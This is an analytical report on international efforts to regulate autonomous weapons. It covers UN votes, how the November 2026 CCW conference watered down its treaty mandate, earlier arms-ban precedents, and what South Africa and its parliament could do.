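Better verification might not win over reluctant governments either. Doubts about verification were a major reason the US Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999. The US National Academies published studies of the technical issues in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty. Altmann suspects that governments sometimes use verification as a pretext to avoid arguing openly against arms control.

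### What a parliament could demand to see

A parliament can ask its own army for documents that no foreign inspector would get. According to the Parliament of South Africa, Mpapane told the Arusha panel that such scrutiny could help ensure respect for international law. Procurement is a good place to start because much of the paperwork is already required. SIPRI (2026) notes that during procurement, armies specify how people and machines will interact, carry out legal reviews and check that a system works. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, add that the contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove. They want governments to publish their expectations, including acceptable error rates and testing requirements.

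For a drone with targeting software, a defence committee could ask for the following.

| Document | What members could learn |
|---|---|
| The army's technical requirements | Whether it asked for a mode that attacks without approval |
| The weapons review, with the software version | Whether lawyers reviewed the version in use |
| Test results by setting | How often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones in towns as well as deserts |
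| Contract terms on updates and logs | Whether the supplier can change the targeting without permission, and who holds the records |
| A sample of approval records | How long operators take and how often they refuse |

Members would need an independent engineer to interpret some of this, and the army would want to present the most sensitive parts in private. Goussac and Boulanin warn that commercial secrecy and a lack of technical knowledge make suppliers' claims hard to assess. Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* recommends that a country importing its software check before purchase that the system can be audited and that it won't become dependent on the supplier.

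Compliance with some proposed rules would be easy to check but would prove little. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. A log could show that an operator waited five seconds, but not that the operator looked at the target. ARI also proposes that suppliers document their tests in a standard format before winning a contract, which would give legislators more useful information.

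Section 56 of the constitution lets South Africa's National Assembly summon officials and demand documents, but getting useful answers is harder. The Democratic Alliance's *South Africa* (2026), a party press release from June, complained that the armed forces had told the defence committee far too little about three deployments costing almost R111 million. In November, officials redrafting the national AI policy told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it, according to Whitehead's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026). That policy is civilian, and secrecy is usually a bigger obstacle with weapons. A committee that wants to see targeting records would probably have to make access to them a condition of approving the money, before the army signs the contract.

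## Which states want a treaty, and why did the November 2026 conference not start negotiations?

Judging by votes at the United Nations, few states oppose action on autonomous weapons. The First Committee has approved a resolution on them every autumn since 2023, each time with support from more than 90% of the states that voted.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | What states asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
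| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the expert group's elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations among CCW members on further rules |

Eight fewer states voted in 2025 than in 2024, so the dip in 2025 doesn't mean that support fell. The full UN General Assembly votes again some weeks after the committee, often with more states present. It passed the 2025 text by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to its record.

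The number of yes votes barely changed, but what states were voting for changed a lot. In 2023, according to the United Nations, states stressed that the problem was urgent and asked the secretary-general to collect views for a report. A government could vote for that without wanting any new rules. A year later, the committee called for the first talks in New York to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The resolution did not raise the prospect of negotiations until 2025, according to the group's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In October 2026, states asked CCW members to start negotiations, and 163 governments still voted yes.

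Even that vote did not commit a government to a treaty, because a state can vote for negotiations in New York and then insist on voluntary rules in Geneva. Britain, France and Germany neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained, but they had reservations about a binding protocol when the CCW met in November 2026.

A no vote or an abstention is also hard to interpret. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia were the only states to vote against the 2023 resolution. India has long argued that the subject belongs in the CCW, so its vote was partly an objection to the forum. China abstained, although it says it could accept a treaty under the right conditions. The United States did not vote against the resolution in 2023, but it had joined the opponents by October 2026.

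The CCW has 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 governments that voted yes in New York in October could not take part in the November decision.

### The count of 98 states

A better measure of support for a treaty comes from the CCW conference. Halfway through it, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Jurist, the group's monitors counted both states that supported a binding instrument and states that were merely open to negotiating one. A government that demanded a treaty within a year would therefore count the same as one willing to go along with the majority.

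The figure is still plausible. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. If all 98 states in the campaign's count were parties to the CCW, they would be about three quarters of its members.

Earlier counts covered governments that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, which left open whether the result would be binding. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number passed 70 during the expert group's March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined. By August the supporters included 66 CCW parties, just over half the membership,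 according to Stop Killer Robots. The rise from 42 to 98 therefore doesn't show that support for a treaty more than doubled in 14 months, though support probably did grow.

### The states that pushed for a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort in Geneva. They wanted the CCW to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report. Brazil's delegate told the conference that autonomous weapons were already in use and that "we are late" in writing rules for them.

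None of the seven is a leading maker of military drones, so they would give up little under a treaty. It could also help them, because they can't match the arsenals of larger powers and depend more on law to restrain those powers. But self-interest doesn't fully explain their support. Most of Belgium's NATO allies were more cautious than it was, and Belgium was also the first country to ban landmines and cluster munitions in its own law, years before there was a treaty on either.

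South Africa was not part of this group, though it had worked with members of it before. In 2016 it joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Nigeria in proposing the UN talks that produced the nuclear weapons ban. South African legislators had called for a treaty in Arusha six weeks before the November conference, but accounts of the conference by Reuters, Jurist and the Norwegian writer Magnus Løvold don't mention a South African contribution. This suggests that South Africa did not take a leading part, though it is weak evidence about what its diplomats did in closed meetings.

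Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. Its rival India has a larger army and a much larger defence budget, so Pakistan would probably lose a race to build these weapons. On the second day of the conference, Pakistan said that states faced "one defining decision that makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". The remark was reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in a newsletter that openly favours new law.

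Ukraine, China and Iran were more surprising supporters. Bot Mutiny reported that the Guardian listed all three among states that supported or were willing to have a new protocol. A protocol based on the expert group's definition would not restrict most of Ukraine's drones and could increase pressure on Russia over drones that choose their own targets. This may explain Ukraine's position, or its government may simply think the rules are right. Iran had abstained in 2023, before the American and Israeli bombing campaign.

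China's support was still conditional. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it also defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. Among other criteria, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept that ban and keep almost everything its large drone industry might build. It also risked little by voicing support in Geneva while Russia and the United States were blocking negotiations. Its support would be more convincing if it accepted the expert group's broader definition in a binding text.

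### Britain, France and Germany

Reports differ on where Britain, France and Germany stood. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian grouped them with Japan, South Korea and Turkey as states that resisted new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. But the same account said European and NATO states were open to a protocol. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounted a Politico report that distinguished between the three more carefully. Two EU diplomats said Britain had resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument", a phrase that leaves its legal force open.

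Politico's version is more convincing because it fits France and Germany's record. In 2017, the two countries proposed a political declaration on autonomous weapons as a compromise between a treaty and no action. The French idea also appeared almost word for word in one of the conference's last drafts.

All three countries are rearming because of Russia. They presumably worry that a treaty would bind them but not Russia, and that it could complicate operations with American forces. They also don't want to be seen blocking humanitarian law that most of Europe supports. A text that left open whether it was binding would let them avoid choosing between accepting a treaty and blocking one.

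### The states that opposed binding rules

As the conference opened, the Austrian newspaper Heute named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the four states blocking a ban on killer robots (*Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot*, 2026). Diplomats cited by Politico added Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey. The official argument, which the United States and Russia have made in most detail, is that existing law is enough. Each state also has practical reasons for opposing a treaty.

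Autonomous weapons help Russia get past Ukrainian jamming. The United States is investing in them too. Stanciuc noted that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before US diplomats arrived in Geneva. American planners expect to have to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles in a war over Taiwan, and swarms of cheap drones are one way to do that.

Israel makes and exports loitering munitions such as the Harpy. It also has a small population and depends on automatic defences against rockets. India has disputed borders with both China and Pakistan and has said that a binding treaty would be premature. Turkey has built a successful drone export industry. South Korea and Japan have fewer and fewer young people to recruit and are close to large, hostile armies, so machines that need fewer soldiers appeal to both.

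Russia and the United States could have let other states adopt a protocol without joining it. They probably objected because a protocol adopted by consensus would look like the standard for everyone, and a state outside it would have to defend each autonomous weapon it used or sold. The United States would also have had allies who had accepted limits it hadn't, which makes joint operations harder. This suggests that opponents expect a treaty to affect them even if they never sign it.

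### The dispute over observers

CCW members had recently avoided open arguments by keeping their meetings short. Reaching Critical Will reported that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes because delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report. Arthur Kafeero of Uganda had agreed to preside on the understanding that the meeting would be brief. The Seventh Review Conference was due to last five days and decide what would follow the expert group, so members could not avoid arguments in the same way.

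The trouble began the week before the conference, on 12 and 13 November, when Russia refused to accept the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosives left over from war, unless members limited when observers could speak. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons*, Russia's real target was the European Union. The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

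Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any member complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole observer session would stop. For example, if the EU had criticised an attack on Kyiv, Russia could have called the remark political and also silenced the Red Cross and every campaign group waiting to speak. Ireland, which held the EU's rotating presidency, called this "a prospective veto" on what observers say. The United States, Britain and Panama also objected. Both smaller meetings ended without an agenda.

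Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia also blocked the agenda at the opening session of the main conference on Monday 16 November.

The complaint about the EU had some basis. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that, in his personal view, many delegations see the EU as disruptive and hypocritical because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza or the attacks on Iran. But all 27 EU countries are CCW members and can make the same criticisms, so keeping the EU quiet would have spared Russia little criticism. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that diplomats in the talks thought Russia was deliberately wasting time and the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept.

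In most UN bodies a majority could have settled the matter with a vote, but the CCW doesn't have that option. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office has written that its consensus practice "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". The requirement lets one state hold up work that matters to 127 others in exchange for a concession on something else. If consensus were only an aspiration, delegations would still look for wording everyone could accept, but they could act even if one state held out.

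With the agenda blocked, members discussed autonomous weapons in informal meetings for the rest of the week. This gave Russia much of what it wanted, because the EU and the other observers had to stay out of the informal talks. States outside the convention were also excluded. Egypt, which has signed the CCW but never ratified it, could not join the discussion even though it had co-sponsored the October UN resolution that asked CCW members to negotiate. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the conference chair in protest.

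### How "negotiate a protocol" became "elaborate an instrument"

The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold reported that a clear majority supported it early in the week, and about a dozen states backed a stricter deadline of one year. The United States instead proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed the American timetable and said states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

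The wording then changed at least six times in about two days.

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, later an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
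| Saturday, 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

By Thursday evening, all the important words were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that someone has not accepted. Delegates also disagreed about what the new rules would do. Under one draft, they would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, and add to it only "where necessary". A protocol that only codified the law could still help commanders who want clear instructions, but it could hardly ban a weapon that an army now considers legal.

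The term "framework protocol", which appeared on Friday afternoon, confused people. The CCW is already a framework treaty, and Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a framework inside a framework would be. The term was still useful because it kept the word "protocol", which supporters wanted, while making it sound less definite.

That night, supporters gave up the protocol in stages. They first offered an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. By 2:00 a.m. on Saturday, the text no longer specified any legal status. Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were gone an hour and a half later, and the chair announced the agreement after 4:00 a.m.

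Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. This may have been true, and it also gave Russia a strong bargaining position, because other diplomats couldn't persuade someone who had no authority to agree. They could only drop the word "negotiations" or leave without a decision.

Supporters of a treaty had more to lose if the conference ended without a decision. The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW would have had no body working on autonomous weapons, a good result for states that wanted no new rules. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared ending up with nothing. Each side knew how much the other had to lose, which helps explain why nearly every change favored the states that wanted no new rules.

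Russia got what it had sought. Løvold concludes that the United States did too, but this is less accurate. The United States had asked for five years of work on guidelines and had to accept two years of work on an instrument that could still be binding. Both countries had pushed for weaker wording during the week, and the promise of a binding result had disappeared by 2:00. Russia then insisted on the last two deletions, of "negotiate" and of "prohibitions and restrictions". If Russia had accepted the 2:00 text, the CCW might now be negotiating, although possibly over a non-binding document.

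The US government said that week that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but this did not change the American position in Geneva.

### What the conference adopted

The final decision gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law. The group must report back in 2028. According to Jurist, it will also recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The decision neither mentions nor rules out a legally binding instrument, a ban or a restriction.

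Rauf told Deen that members approved this decision without formally adopting the conference's agenda or rules of procedure. They had come to carry out a general review of the convention, but did not because they spent the week on informal talks.

The mandate goes further than the group's previous ones, but it differs from the text that supporters proposed on Monday. In 2021, members told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), which it could have done with a list of ideas. In 2023, they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", which could have been a list of provisions. Now they want the instrument itself, so the group has to write a complete document.

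The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks and said it showed that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results", Reuters reported. The Swiss foreign ministry called the deal a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

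The Red Cross said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", which most members had wanted, and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the result "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. These criticisms are based on the absence of the words "negotiate", "legally binding" and "prohibitions and restrictions" from the decision.

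### How much the wording matters

The change of verb is the least important of the changes. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted a binding treaty five years later, so a mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty. But that resolution named a convention as the goal, while the CCW decision names only an instrument.

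CCW members have turned an undefined instrument into binding law before. In 2002 they agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosives left behind after wars, without settling its legal status. A year later they adopted it as the convention's fifth protocol, which obliges parties to clear or help clear unexploded shells and bombs. This is the best precedent for Thöni's view. It is also a partial exception to the Guardian's statement that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, because the protocol is new law but covers cleanup after a war, not which weapons armies may use.

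The word "negotiate" doesn't guarantee a treaty either. In 2007 CCW members gave themselves a mandate to negotiate a proposal on cluster munitions, and in 2011 they failed to agree. Campaigners therefore make too much of the loss of the word. The deleted reference to prohibitions and restrictions is a greater loss, because it would have specified what the instrument had to contain. Delegates who want the instrument only to describe existing law can now say that the group doesn't have to write anything more.

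The comparison with 2002 is also less encouraging than it first appears. No major army needed to leave unexploded shells in the ground to win a war, and the fifth protocol, which Russia joined, requires many things only "where feasible". A treaty on autonomous weapons would require Russia to give up something it seems to find useful in a war it is fighting now, and the United States to limit a command it has just created. Unless those interests change, another two years of drafting will not by itself bring either country closer to a treaty.

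Russian and American interests could still change. Ukraine is also developing autonomous drones, and Russian commanders may come to fear those drones more than they value their own. An American administration could decide that it wants limits on China's weapons, which would require accepting limits on its own. Neither has happened yet, but a mandate that continues the group's work until 2028 would give both governments somewhere to negotiate if either did.

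Under the decision, the other members cannot proceed without the states that object, because both the instrument's content and its adoption as a protocol will need consensus. Before CCW members can discuss the instrument, Russia has to accept an agenda, and the dispute over when the EU may speak is still unresolved.

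## Could willing states make a treaty without the major military powers?

Willing states can write a treaty without the major military powers, as they have done for landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Russia can block a protocol in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but it can't stop other governments from negotiating one elsewhere. The effect of such a treaty on the armed forces of states that don't join is less clear.

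### Ways around the veto

One option is to negotiate the treaty through the UN General Assembly. A group of states drafts a resolution that convenes a conference, sets its dates and describes what it should produce. If a majority votes for the resolution, the UN provides the rooms and interpreters, and all 193 member states can take part. The conference can then adopt a treaty by vote, usually with a two-thirds majority, unless its rules require consensus. Under consensus, any state can block the treaty, as in the CCW.

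The other route is a conference called by one or more governments. The hosts ask other states to endorse a short declaration of what the treaty should do. States that refuse can usually watch but not vote. The hosts also have to find the money for the conference, including for delegates from poorer countries.

On either route, the treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified it. The landmine ban needed 40 ratifications and the nuclear ban 50.

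Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes a further option that stays formally inside the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a party can send the UN secretary-general a written proposal for a new protocol. If a majority of parties (currently 65) agrees, the secretary-general convenes a conference open to all states. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 parties supported moving to negotiations by September 2026, so the proposal may have enough support. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia would surely argue that it could still block the result.

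The General Assembly has already hosted talks on autonomous weapons, though not negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *UN General Assembly informal consultations in New York explores widespread concerns* reports that 96 states met in New York in May 2025. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* says the meeting lasted only two days because states that wanted to keep the subject in the CCW had pushed hard to limit it.

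### How states made four earlier treaties

The landmine ban began after a CCW conference agreed only to new restrictions on mines. In October 1996, 75 states that wanted more met in Ottawa, where the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them back to sign a ban by the end of 1997. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) attributes the speed of the talks partly to that deadline and partly to an entry condition. A state could negotiate fully at the final conference in Oslo only if it had signed a declaration committing it to finish a treaty that year. The United States sought exceptions in the talks, failed to get them and did not join the treaty.

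Norway followed the same model for cluster munitions. On the last day of the CCW's 2006 Review Conference, which had refused to open negotiations, Norway announced that it would start its own. A small group of states wrote the drafts and avoided the square brackets that took up so much time in Geneva in November 2026. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin.

The Arms Trade Treaty took much longer, because the General Assembly let its negotiating conferences work by consensus. The first conference failed in July 2012, when the United States asked for more time. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

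The conference that negotiated the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 met for only about four weeks and could adopt the treaty by vote. The Netherlands voted against it and could have blocked it under a consensus rule. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, so none of the treaty's members had warheads to destroy.

| Treaty | Route | From launch to adoption | Parties now | Main absentees | Best evidence of effect |
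|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | Independent | 11 months | 162 | United States, Russia, China, India | Far fewer producers and 55 million mines destroyed |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Independent | 15 months | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | Members destroyed their stocks |
| Arms trade, 2013 | General Assembly | Over 6 years | About 116 | United States, Russia, India | Some court cases over export licences |
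| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | General Assembly | Under 7 months | About 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states and the rest of NATO | No effect on arsenals so far |

The landmine ban has the strongest record. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still made them or reserved the right to. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013.

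Land mine casualties have since risen, reaching 6,929 in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Half of these were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. In Syria many people returned to mined land after the Assad government fell, so the recent rise is weak evidence about whether members obey the ban. Deminers cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), though UN News (2025) reported that at least 57 states and other areas still had mines in the ground.

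By 2022, members of the cluster munitions ban had destroyed 99% of the stocks they had declared, including 178 million bomblets. Human Rights Watch knew of no reported use by any member. Britain, France and Germany had owned large stocks, so they appear to have made a real sacrifice by joining.

The Arms Trade Treaty has had a more modest effect. In 2024 a Dutch appeal court relied partly on it when ordering the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel, but the global arms trade has not clearly shrunk.

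### Do states that stay out behave differently?

The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War. This restraint appears to reflect stigma, but the Mine Ban Treaty can't explain all of it, because the United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, before the treaty existed. The restraint was also limited, since the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

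Pressure on companies may have achieved more. Norway's state pension fund excluded the American firm Textron because it made cluster bombs. Textron stopped making them in 2016, even though the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. The company said the political climate made it difficult to get approval for foreign sales. The United States had just held back deliveries to Saudi Arabia over civilian deaths in Yemen, so the war there probably mattered as much as the treaty did.

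A treaty can also complicate cooperation between allies. After Norway and Britain joined the cluster munitions ban, the United States removed its cluster munitions from both countries. Yet American cluster shells on their way to Ukraine reportedly crossed Germany, which is also a member. The treaty lets members fight alongside states that use these weapons. NATO countries wanted this concession, but it weakens their leverage.

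These pressures work best on a company that needs customers or an army that has alternatives. They have done very little to restrain Russia in Ukraine.

### The withdrawals near Russia

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine ban between December 2025 and February 2026. In March 2025, Lithuania had become the first country to leave the cluster munitions ban, which the other four had never joined.

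Ukraine could not leave the landmine ban in the same way, because a withdrawal, which normally takes effect after six months, does not take effect while the country is at war. Ukraine instead said it was suspending the treaty, a step that Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, called unlawful. ABC News reported that the survey's 2026 edition found Ukraine had been using mines.

Supporters can point out that the treaty still has 162 members, that Lebanon joined recently, and that Norway has stayed in even though it also borders Russia. The five governments withdrew through a public legal procedure before acquiring weapons they had promised not to have, which suggests that the treaty had constrained them. But it constrained them only until they felt threatened, and a ban that members leave when war seems likely protects civilians less than you would expect from its number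 of members.

The same thing could happen to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Poland or Finland would probably refuse to give up a drone that can destroy Russian tanks despite jamming, or would leave the treaty in a crisis. Negotiators could reduce that risk by allowing such attacks within limits and banning only weapons that armies need less. They could also copy the rule against leaving during a war, although Ukraine's case shows that a government under attack may ignore it.

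### How far the lessons apply to autonomous weapons

The landmine ban makes a new treaty look easier than it would be. By the 1990s, many officers thought they could manage without anti-personnel mines, whereas armies are only now learning what they can do with autonomous weapons.

Stigma depends partly on people recognising the forbidden weapon. A photograph of a landmine next to a child's shoe makes the danger obvious, but a photograph of a burnt-out truck would not show whether an autonomous weapon had destroyed it. Public opinion might still help. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cited a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. However, one of the organisations behind the survey, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for such rules, and it is easier to support a treaty in a survey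 than to refuse a weapon in wartime.

Financial pressure would also be weaker than it was on cluster bomb makers. A fund could exclude Textron because cluster bombs were a distinct product. Autonomous targeting is harder to single out, because a drone maker can sell a remotely piloted aircraft and add the feature later in an update, and the company that made the aircraft's computer chip sells the same chip for factory robots.

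Export markets are more promising. If many governments refused to buy drones that could attack people without human approval, Turkish or Israeli firms might make a version that requires it. They could still supply other customers with software that doesn't. But if buyers required test results and control over updates, their contracts would at least show the difference between the two versions.

Software is cheap to copy, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would share a problem with the landmine ban, which binds governments and leaves it to them to stop armed groups. Armed groups newly used mines in 12 countries in 2025, nine of them in Africa, according to ABC News. A group that can buy a small drone may one day install targeting software written by someone else, so treaty members would also need to make it a crime to supply such software to armed groups and cooperate in tracing suppliers.

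A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has the best chance of repeating the landmine ban's success. It is simple to explain, the weapons' victims would be visible, and most armies could accept it while keeping their missile defences and radar-hunting drones. Even then, the ban would first affect its members' own armies and weapons purchases.

### Leave the CCW or stay?

The argument for leaving the CCW is that members can veto proposals, which has kept them from adopting any binding rule on autonomous weapons since talks began in 2014. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that negotiating in the General Assembly would include more states and allow a fuller discussion of the human consequences. Negotiating there would also let states restore the references to human rights law and ethics that the expert group cut in September.

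The main argument for staying in the CCW is that Russia, the United States, China, India, Israel and Turkey all belong to it. A protocol they accepted would restrict existing weapons, while a treaty among countries without such weapons would mostly restrict future purchases. Human Rights Watch replies that producers also join independent talks, noting that more than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in Norway's process. But that count doesn't reflect the size of each stockpile, and Russia, China and the United States did not take part.

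Human Rights Watch also says independent treaties can attract more members than the CCW. The landmine ban has, with 162 members to the CCW's 128, but the cluster munitions and nuclear bans have not. Even a large membership doesn't make up for the absence of states that produce the weapons.

Another objection is that leaving could deepen the divide between the two camps. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) criticises "ban or bust" thinking and suggests that states may agree on more than they realise. States provisionally accepted a long list of elements in December 2025, which supports this, although Russia and the United States then helped to cut the list.

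Supporters can negotiate in a consensus forum and still take the text to a vote if a few states block it, as happened with the Arms Trade Treaty. They could work in the CCW until 2028 and announce now that they will go to the General Assembly if the CCW has not produced a binding protocol by then. Russia could still delay the talks, but delay alone would no longer prevent a treaty. SIPRI (2025) advised states that want an instrument to build on the expert group's rolling text whatever forum they choose, so the earlier drafting would not be wasted.

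Supporters risk weakening the text to win Russian and American consent, failing to get it, and then putting the weak version to a vote. They should therefore keep the stronger December text as their own draft, because a majority vote achieves little if it adopts a compromise with states that aren't going to join.

### Proposals for a separate process in 2026

No government appears to have launched a separate process by early December 2026. In March, the expert group's chair warned that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed to agree, ThePrint reported.

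The most ambitious formal proposal of the autumn was for talks inside the CCW. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the seven states leading the push for a treaty wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer then suggested 15 days in each of the next two years. Belgium warned in October that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW, but it did not announce an alternative.

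After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots had said in August that the forum mattered less than starting negotiations. Tariq Rauf told Deen that treaty supporters were increasingly prepared to leave, but that a process like Norway's would depend on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028. That seems right, because the states that settled for the weak mandate in November will probably want to try it before leaving.

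So far, then, there is no separate process for South Africa to join.

### What South Africa could do

South Africa asked the CCW in December 2021 to begin "concrete negotiations" on new law, according to Human Rights Watch. It could now co-sponsor a General Assembly resolution that sets a date for a treaty conference and allows it to decide by vote. The First Committee's next regular session is in autumn 2027, which leaves time to recruit other African governments.

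Campaigners count 130 countries in favour of a treaty, just above two thirds of the UN's members. But some of them want to negotiate only in the CCW. Automated Decision Research noted that the 42 states that backed the rolling text in September 2025 said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW". A resolution that moved the talks to New York would therefore probably get fewer votes than the 163 that L.37 received in October.

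Hosting a conference would take more money and commitment. South Africa has some experience, since Johannesburg hosted one of the meetings that prepared the landmine ban in 1997. A regional conference would be a cheaper start, and African governments could use it to agree on what they want before the larger talks begin. If the organizers invited military officers and arms companies as well as campaigners, they would also learn which rules an army with little money could follow.

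National rules would take the least diplomacy. Parliament could forbid the armed forces to use autonomous weapons that target people, and require export licences to forbid buyers from adding that function later. The rule for the armed forces would change little, because South Africa is not known to have such weapons. The export condition would be a better test of the government's commitment, since a company like Milkor might lose a sale over it. Officials would also have to define the banned function precisely enough for a licence, and any later treaty could draw on that definition.
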